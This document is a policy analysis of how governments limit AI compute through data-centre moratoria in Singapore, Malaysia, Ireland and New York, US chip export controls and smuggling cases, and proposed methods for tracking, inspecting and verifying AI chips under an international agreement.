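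Singapore's government imposed the pause by no longer releasing state land for data centres and by stopping companies from developing them on state land already in use. A landlord can enforce such a rule by refusing a site, without measuring power use. But companies could still complete some existing projects and expansions, as Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* reports. Facebook had announced a 150 MW centre in September 2018, and Data Center Dynamics suspects that it announced early to get the project started before the pause.

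Singapore lifted the pause in January 2022 and replaced it with small, competitive allocations. *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022), from IMDA, the government's digital-industry agency, required winners to have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower and efficient computing equipment. The government had planned to allocate up to 60 MW, but the Economic Development Board (EDB, 2023) announced about 80 MW for four operators. Singapore provisionally allocated another 200 MW in August 2026, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026).

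Singapore's data centre capacity kept growing. It rose from about 1,000 MW in 2021, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), to more than 1,400 MW by February 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity* (2026). The 80 MW awarded in 2023 could explain only a fifth of that rise. Projects approved before the pause probably explain much of the rest, though the two ministries may have counted capacity differently. The property consultancy Knight Frank puts live IT capacity at only 1,118 MW, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*.

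Meanwhile, Johor, the Malaysian state across the border, almost caught up. Its operating capacity grew from 94 MW in 2023 to 1,110 MW in the first half of 2026, with another 602 MW under construction, according to figures from the property company Cushman & Wakefield reported in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). Fortune (2025) gave a much higher figure for 2024, over 1,500 MW. That probably includes unfinished sites, because *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by the regional economic research office AMRO, lists only 397 MW of existing supply that year.

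At least one company moved because of the pause. Bridge Data Centres had planned to expand in Singapore, but sped up its expansion in Malaysia instead and announced a 100 MW campus in Johor. AMRO agrees that the pause helped Johor, but also credits cheap electricity, plentiful water, tax breaks, and Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China. Johor's data centres are also close enough to Singapore to use its undersea cables and skilled workers.

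Most of Johor's capacity opened after Singapore had lifted its pause. Singapore's policy could still have contributed to this growth, because data centres take years to build and the later allocations were too small for the largest companies. The pilot considered only projects of 10 to 30 MW. But demand for AI was rising everywhere, so Johor would probably have attracted some of these projects anyway.

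Johor has since introduced limits. It rejected about 30% of the applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because applicants could not show that they would use resources sustainably. In November 2025 it decided to stop approving the most basic types of data centre, which can use up to 50 million litres of water a day, according to The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025). EdgeProp reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that the government had stopped new data centres unrelated to AI or advanced technology, while those that advance AI "are easily approved". This policy favours the data centres that a cap on AI compute would restrict.

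### Ireland's grid-connection rules

Ireland restricted data centres' connections to the electricity grid. The data centres cluster around Dublin, where the network was running short of capacity. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told the grid companies to consider, when a data centre applied to connect, whether the area was short of power, whether the site could generate its own electricity, and whether it would cut its demand when asked.

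EirGrid, Ireland's national grid operator, did not expect to offer new connections around Dublin until about 2028, although the regulator set no maximum in megawatts and did not call its policy a ban.

Companies that already had connection agreements could keep building and filling their sites. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity therefore rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Some developers without a grid connection looked to the gas network instead, so they could generate their own power.

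In December 2025 the regulator began allowing new data centres to connect to the grid again, subject to conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power it requests from the grid. After a transition period, it must also meet 80% of its annual demand with electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland. These conditions raise the cost of a data centre, but a company that can afford to meet them may build one of any size the grid can accommodate.

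### New York's 2026 moratorium

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first American state to pause large new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain permits for sites that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. The order covers expansions as well as new buildings.

It is narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists what it leaves out:

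- applications that the department had already judged complete
- permits from local governments
- facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including the state's own Empire AI consortium

The pause also covers only discretionary permits, which officials can refuse. Hodgson Russ, another law firm, points out that a developer can go ahead if it needs no such permit from the department. The research exemption could be hard to police if a company used an exempt site for commercial AI.

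Developers cannot avoid the order by starting a large campus with a small building, because the state looks at the whole project's power needs. *What New York's Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* (2026), by the data-centre research company DC Byte, describes a planned AI campus at Niagara Falls that would use only 25 MW in its first phase but later pass 50 MW. DC Byte thinks building in phases is unlikely to exempt the campus from the pause.

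Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but the order sets no deadline, Phillips Lytle (2026) notes. The pause runs until the Department of Public Service finishes an environmental review. The department must also hold a technical conference by the end of December and publish proposals for connecting large electricity users by 12 February 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026).

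New York's pause on new hyperscale data centres leaves existing capacity untouched. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* counts four very large data centres already running in the state and 39 with applications pending. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW to the grid by May 2026, but DC Byte finds only a little over 2,000 MW in committed and early-stage projects, so estimates of how much capacity the pause could hold back depend on which figure is used. A government that used connection requests as its baseline could claim a large cut by refusing projects that developers were unlikely to build.

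It is too early to measure how many projects will leave. DC Byte expects projects that are under construction and have their state permits to continue, but thinks some early-stage projects could move to competing markets. Other markets have plenty of room for them. The whole New York and New Jersey market had 657 MW in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia.

The state legislature wants to go further. In June it passed a bill for a one-year moratorium with a 20 MW threshold, exempting projects already under construction. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that on 2 December supporters were still urging Hochul to sign the bill.

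### State bills and the federal proposal

American lawmakers used to compete for data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 32% of the bills in a 2025 survey offered or increased incentives, compared with 11% of those in the 2026 legislatures. By the end of July, 47 of the 2026 bills had passed. Sixteen imposed new regulations and nine cut existing incentives, but none was a statewide moratorium.

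DC Byte reports that fifteen states had considered statewide restrictions by late July. New York's restrictions were in force, six proposals were still active, one had been carried over, six had failed and a governor had vetoed one. According to the Rockefeller Institute, a Virginia bill would have covered sites as small as 1 MW, while bills in Minnesota and Oklahoma set the threshold at 100 MW.

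Maine's legislature approved a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*, says instead that the measure fell one vote short, which does not fit the other accounts unless it refers to a later vote. Local opposition may matter more than any of these bills. Zafar cites Data Center Watch's count of at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents or officials blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

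Texas has chosen disclosure over a pause. Under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, new electricity users of 75 MW or more must tell the utility about their backup generators and about any similar request for service they have made elsewhere in the state. The second requirement helps planners avoid counting one project several times.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442). Its moratorium has no fixed end date, and Bernard reports that it could end only after the adoption of comprehensive AI safety laws, broad labour protections and measures to protect local communities. The act is unusual in tying construction to AI safety, a concern that Bernard found almost entirely absent from state bills, even though it motivates some local activists. Congress had enacted no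 data-centre bill by the end of July.

### Why a megawatt limit is not a compute limit

Suppose a government limits a data centre to 100 MW in total, and its PUE is 1.3. That leaves about 77 MW for the computers. An Nvidia H100, with its share of the server around it, draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts. A chip from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, draws about 1.8 kilowatts in a large system but is about 2.5 times as fast. If the owner replaces one with the other, the building changes like this:

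| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Number of chips | 59,000 | 43,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 59,000 | 107,000 |
| Time to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation | 49 days | 27 days |

The building does about 80% more computing with the same electricity and fewer chips. To keep the building's compute constant, the government would have to lower the limit from 100 MW to about 55 MW.

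Refitting a hall is harder than swapping one server for another, because newer chips are packed more tightly and often need liquid cooling. But the owner may not need new land or a larger grid connection. Better cooling can also lower an older building's PUE, and a drop from 1.6 to 1.3 frees enough power for 23% more computing. According to IMDA, Singapore helps pay for more efficient computing equipment in data centres. This subsidy suits a government that wants to save electricity, but it would undermine a cap on compute.

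Owners may also have unused power capacity to grow into. EdgeProp reports that Malaysia's data centres were drawing 603 MW in June 2025, only 47% of the maximum demand they had declared. They could have doubled their consumption without requesting more power.

A company can also generate its own electricity, as some of China's hidden Bitcoin miners did with private hydropower. A limit on grid connections does not cover power from an on-site gas turbine. New York's order is better designed because it counts all the power a site can consume. A large turbine would probably also need a state air permit. But some American bills encourage or require data centres to supply their own power so that households do not pay for it. If developers can do this cheaply, grid capacity will constrain AI less.

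Megawatts still put a rough upper bound on compute for any given generation of chips. For example, 5 MW cannot power 59,000 H100s. But thresholds chosen for the grid are high by the standards of AI regulation. With the same Blackwell chips, a site just under New York's 50 MW threshold could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 54 days. The moratorium would not cover that site, yet it could still train a model that reaches the compute threshold in New York's RAISE Act.

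### The case for a moratorium and the case against relying on one

The best argument for a pause is that a data centre is much easier to stop before it is built. All three places let existing sites keep running, so any capacity that opens before the rules are ready is likely to stay. Mitch Jones of the campaign group Food & Water Watch told Inside Climate News that data centres threaten electricity bills, water and air quality, and that communities need time to learn about them. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund wants statewide standards partly because strict rules in one town can push a project into the next.

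A 100 MW data centre is slow to build and hard to hide, so even a limit on construction that some projects escaped might delay the growth of compute, especially if it covered a whole country. This gives people who want to slow AI a further reason to support a pause.

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue that a pause is not enough and stress the need to hold companies accountable. New York's order illustrates their point, since suspending permits for new sites does not regulate the four large ones already running. But the order also requires the state to study the grid, water use and who should pay for upgrades, so it could lead to the oversight they want if officials finish the work.

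Mark McManus, who leads a union of plumbers and pipefitters, says the moratorium destroys well-paid union jobs. It may also do less to hold down household bills than its supporters hope. New Yorkers' energy bills have risen 68% since 2019, but DC Byte, whose customers include the data-centre industry, attributes this mainly to older problems such as poor infrastructure planning and slow permitting. Jonathan Koomey, an energy-efficiency researcher, told Scientific American that society needs some data centres and should focus on where to put them.

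For a cap on AI compute, the location of data centres matters less than how much computing they do. A bank may need servers near New York, but a company can train a model at almost any site with enough power. A state moratorium is therefore likely to move training more than reduce it. A national moratorium would also rule out sites in Virginia and Texas, but companies could still put their chips in Johor, Malaysia, unless export rules stopped them.

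## US limits on AI chip exports and the smuggling that followed

The US government largely decides whether a company can fill a data centre in Johor with Nvidia's best chips. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and American export rules still apply when someone in a third country resells one. These rules are the main existing attempt to limit how many AI chips a country can hold. They are meant to keep China behind in AI, not to slow AI everywhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

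### How BIS rates a chip

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip processes them twice as fast but they are half as long.

The first limits, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 only just met both thresholds. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, a similarly slowed version of the H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

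In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed test and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without the density test, a designer could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the limit. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling some chips just under the limit, according to STR Trade's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

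Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP was 2,368, and the limit for a chip of its density was 2,400. That is only 15% of the H100's score, but the H20 has faster memory, and memory often limits how quickly a chip can answer a chatbot user. A chip that was poor for training was therefore still good for inference. The current rules on sales to China take memory into account:

| Rules of | What BIS measured | Nvidia chip that stayed within the limits |
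|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP and connection speed | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | H20 |
| January 2026 | TPP and memory speed | H200 (with a licence) |

### The country caps of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped how many AI chips most of the world could buy. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy chips without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. All other countries, including India, Switzerland and Yemen, could buy chips up to a limit.

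The US limited AI chip exports to 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to 49,901 H100s. A government could get up to twice as much by promising to protect the chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

Setting the cap in TPP avoided a weakness of limits in megawatts, because an owner who replaced H100s with faster chips would have been allowed fewer of them. By CSIS's conversion, the same allowance covered about 22,000 Nvidia B200s or 13,000 GB300s.

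But a lot of chips did not count towards the cap:

- A company could buy up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence if it notified BIS. Thirty companies buying that many would together have exceeded the national cap.
- A local company that met strict security conditions could have had its own allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that these chips would not use up the country's share.
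- Approved companies from the United States and its closest allies were also outside the national cap. An American company could place up to 7% of its AI computing in any one capped country.

The cap therefore restricted the country less than it restricted buyers that Washington had not approved. CSIS describes the aim as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10^26 FLOP. The cap alone could not have done that, because a country that put its 49,901 H100s in one cluster and ran them at 40% utilisation would have reached 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

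The caps were never tested. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). CSIS had warned that capped countries would resent being told they could not compete and might gradually build AI systems that did not depend on the United States.

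### Sales to China in 2026

Since January 2026 American companies have been able to apply for licences to sell China chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Officials decide case by case. The seller has to certify that the exports will not delay chip deliveries to American customers, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026). The seller also has to report how many of the chips it has shipped in the United States, because sales to China may not exceed half of that number. Officials still normally refuse licences for faster chips and for exports to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

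Nvidia sent its H200s through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff on them, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved 879,000 of them. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) takes these figures from a House of Representatives committee, which unusually published licensing records. If each chip was about as fast as an H100, BIS approved more than 17 times as much computing power for China in six months as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to India for three years.

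The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", however, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $31,000 each, the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, that would be about 77,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia stopped these shipments in November. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

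### How many chips smugglers move

Smugglers mostly rely on the ordinary chip trade, and the buyer named on the paperwork is often not the real one. Prosecutors in five American cases describe legitimate-looking companies, relabelled goods and transit through Southeast Asia, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate relies on indirect evidence such as press reports of smugglers' deals.

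Prosecutions offer a partial check. The table converts each case into H100s at the same price of about $31,000 each. Newer chips cost more, so the true chip counts may be lower.

| Case | Alleged or admitted value | Rough equivalent in H100s | Outcome or latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, a Texas company | At least $160 million | 5,000 | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
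| Three people at Super Micro, a server maker | At least $2.5 billion | 80,000 | Charged, March 2026 |
| Owner of a California technology company | Over $300 million | 10,000 | Arrested, reported October 2026 |

Prosecutors say the Super Micro group used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). In the California case, they allege that the chips travelled through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Other governments have begun to act too, as in the August case described in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* (Dent, 2026).

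If the Super Micro charges are accurate and most of the servers reached China, one group moved more than half as many chips as the middle estimate for all of 2024. That makes the bottom of the range look too low. The cases are little help in judging the top, because they include only people who were caught.

### Renting chips abroad

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. Renting was not smuggling, because export rules cover the movement of goods and the chip stayed in that country.

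China may have gained more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them. In early 2025 CSIS, using industry data, expected TikTok's owner ByteDance to lease 628 MW of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If half of that powered Blackwell chips, ByteDance could use the equivalent of about 335,000 H100 chips, more than twice the middle estimate for smuggled chips in 2024.

BIS moved to close the gap on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster says the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the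 chips have arrived.

A cluster of 760 H100s at 40% utilisation needs about 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use and small models, but training a frontier model would take too long to be useful.

Enforcement depends heavily on what exporters and data centres know about their customers. They have to find out who owns each customer, directly or indirectly, and a company set up to hide its owner is hard to recognise. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for an app, can qualify for an exemption. An operator might describe training as recommendation work, since both can run on the same chips.

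Another gap in the controls is sales within the United States, which are not exports. Guidance from June 2026 confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). But some Chinese-owned companies inside the country obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

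### Inspectors, penalties and chip location

BIS has few resources for enforcing the chip limits. Its budget for controlling all kinds of sensitive exports was about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, and it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) also contrasts the smugglers' money with the agency's.

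The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how slowly a case can move. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and visited a site in Singapore with local police that June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026, Democrats in Congress were still asking whether officials had halted the inquiry. Megaspeed reportedly arranged $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

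Site visits, known as end-use checks, are also easier to cheat than they sound. One of the five prosecutions that EconoTimes compares involves an inspection of 2,107 servers, which would hold nearly 17,000 chips at eight per server. Counting the servers takes a day or two, but an inspector also has to confirm that they are real, that they contain the chips listed on the licence and that nobody removes the chips after the visit.

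The maximum penalties are severe. A smuggler can get 20 years in prison, and BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a broker buys $100 million of chips and resells them for $150 million. A $200 million fine wipes out the expected profit only if the chance of being caught is at least one in four. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people American police can arrest.

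The November 2026 rule therefore requires more checks before the sale. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but exporters must report them.

Some members of Congress want the chips to help with enforcement. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, proposed to make exported AI chips capable of confirming their location and to require companies to report diverted ones. Nvidia has since developed optional software of this kind. It works by timing a reply:

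1. A trusted server sends the chip a random message.
2. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away.

The nearest Chinese province is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server quickly enough to pass this test cannot be in China. A slow reply does not show that a chip has been moved, since the network may be busy, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip. But if all of an owner's chips stop replying, the agency has reason to ask why, which would help a small agency choose where to send its inspectors. The test cannot detect remote rental, because the rented chip stays where it should be. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes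 in the November rule does not include a location check.

### Does a higher price defeat the limit?

Trade economists object to export bans in general because scarcity encourages smuggling. A ban on chips raises their price in China, which makes smuggling them more profitable. If an H100 costs $31,000 in Singapore and $60,000 in China, a smuggler has $29,000 to cover bribes, shell companies and the risk of getting caught. Stricter enforcement makes smuggling more expensive, but it also makes chips scarcer, so the reward rises again.

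Legal sales with a tariff should weaken this incentive. If Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they wanted for 25% extra, none would pay a smuggler a higher markup. But BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell, and faster chips remained off limits, so many buyers still had a reason to turn to smugglers. Nvidia's halt in November removed most of the legal supply and will probably push smugglers' prices up.

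Supporters of the limits can accept all this and still argue that smuggled chips are too few to make up for the legal ones China cannot buy. Published estimates allow a rough test. American companies were on course to produce about 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that without any chip exports the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing from that year's chips as China. That implies China would produce 0.5 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If smugglers diverted about 4% of American output, the middle estimate for 2024, they would add about another million.

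| Chips reaching China in 2026 | China's new supply (million H100-equivalents) | American output left, as a multiple of China's supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips only | 0.5–1.2 | 21–49 |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.6–2.3 | 11–16 |
| Plus all 879,000 approved chips | 2.5–3.2 | 8–10 |

On these figures, smuggling could nearly double or even triple China's supply and still leave it far behind America's. The calculation combines estimates that rest on different assumptions, and the smuggling figure could be several times too high or too low. But even if smugglers brought three million H100-equivalents into China, American companies would have at least five times as much left. The Institute for Progress thought that unrestricted H200 exports could shrink the American advantage to as little as 1.2 times. Government policy on legal sales therefore affects China's total more than smuggling does.

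The economists are right that a ban creates smugglers, but an export limit can still hold down the total number of chips that reach China. The limits have had a smaller effect on China's AI models than on its chip supply. EconoTimes reports that in November a group of senators cited estimates that China's best models were six to nine months behind America's. Chinese developers have partly made up for having fewer chips by renting them abroad and by using their own more efficiently. An export limit does not prevent these efficiency gains.

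## Checking declared chips and finding undeclared ones

An export limit can work even if officials lose track of some chips, because it only has to hold down one country's total. A ceiling on training runs is harder to enforce, since a single hidden cluster could be used to break it. Inspectors would need to know where nearly all large clusters of AI chips are and what each one is being used for.

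Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: tracking new chips as they leave the factory, monitoring the chips that owners have declared, and finding the ones that nobody has declared. They found much more about monitoring than about the other two tasks in the eight proposals they compared. But monitoring alone is little use if a violator can leave its chips undeclared.

### Tracking new chips

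New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counted fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips.

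Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. The owner would report every later sale or move. Koopmanschap and Barten would normally forbid transfers to unmonitored sites, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for the next few years, because it would have to be large and complex.

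Tracking would also have to cover China's own chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's AI computing capacity, reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. Inspectors would miss Huawei's chips without access to the factories that supply the company.

A registry would also come too late for the chips that companies have already bought, which totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But if tracking new chips worked, the hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would need to search for old chips only once.

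### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors could start without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners report where their chips are, inspectors visit and count a random sample, and cameras then monitor the chips for removal.

Suppose an owner has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500 of them. A random sample of 60 declared chips would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). If only 100 were gone, inspectors would need to sample about 300 to have the same chance of finding one missing. They would also have to check for fakes like those alleged in the Super Micro smuggling case.

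A count shows that the chips are there, but not what they are used for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would have owners declare each large job along with its code and data. Inspectors would then check that the declarations are true and that the declared jobs account for nearly all the work the chips did. They could do this in several ways:

- **Rerunning declared work.** Inspectors pick random segments of a training run, repeat them on computers they trust, and see whether they get roughly the same result.
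- **Measuring power.** Sensors record how much electricity the chips use. If it is more than the declared job needs, the chips may be doing something else as well.
- **Tapping the network.** A device copies a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared job should produce.
- **On-chip reporting.** The chip keeps its own record of what it ran and signs it with a secret key.

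Rerunning a declared job can expose a false description of it, but cannot reveal an undeclared job. Power measurements can reveal one only if it is large enough to stand out from the measurement error. Suppose inspectors cannot account for 5% of a site's computing. At a site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation, that is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month, half the draft treaty's ceiling. At a site with 100,000 H100s, it is 5 × 10^24, five times the ceiling. Baker and colleagues therefore think external sensors suit rules under which a small undeclared share matters little.

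On-chip reporting could be far more precise, but the chip's owner has physical access to it and may be a government with years to attack it. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its reports. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

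A compromise is to put a small secure processor next to the AI chip and enclose both in a tamper-proof case. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Most of the technical methods are not ready:

| Method | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, inspections and cameras | Where declared chips are | Possible now, if inspectors get access |
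| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Companies already collect them |
| Software that distinguishes training from other work | The probable type of job | 95% accurate in one set of tests, but unproven against deliberate disguise |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a job was described truthfully | Needs computers that both sides trust and better tests for faked results |
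| Power sensors | Whether a large undeclared job is running | Needs better models of how much power each job should use |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| On-chip reporting | What the chip ran | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

The last estimate, from research that Ansari cites, means a treaty signed now could not rely on the most precise method until the early 2030s.

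Koopmanschap and Barten still expect monitoring to succeed, because inspectors who remain in doubt could have the chips switched off and check that they stay off, or in the worst case cut power to the whole site. The argument is strong where the host country cooperates. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider legal and commercial objections, or what other countries should do when a government refuses to switch anything off.

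### How secrecy limits inspection

To check a declared job thoroughly, inspectors need the model's weights, data and code. These are an AI company's most valuable secrets, and inspectors from a rival country may have been told to steal them. The inspectors, in turn, worry that the owner will tamper with their equipment or show them a different model.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to check a model without handing it over. One is Confidential Computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have in a limited form. Both sides approve a test program, and the chip runs it on encrypted data and releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. However, the chips may not withstand an attack by a government.

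The other is a jointly guarded computing cluster. The inspectors supply and protect the machines, so they can trust the result. The owner controls what leaves the building, and might allow out only a "pass" or "fail".

Revealing so little information makes theft difficult but also hinders investigation. An inspector who gets a strange result will want to ask follow-up questions, and each answer may reveal a little more. Network taps present a similar tradeoff, because they are useful only if the owner leaves the traffic unencrypted or shares the key, and either could make the model easier to steal.

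Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to counting chips, because inspectors don't need to see any code and their hosts can escort them throughout, as in nuclear inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which was surely more sensitive than a data centre's address.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Sales records are a good place to start looking for undeclared chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. This was easier because five American companies owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

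Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of them, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

A known owner may still keep chips in an unknown place. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, not where the chips are or who is using them, and its figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI uses news reports, building permits and satellite images to locate the buildings that house chips. Its *Methodology* estimates that the resulting database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier figure of 15%. The database concentrates on large, recent sites, so a government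 that also looked for smaller ones should be able to find more.

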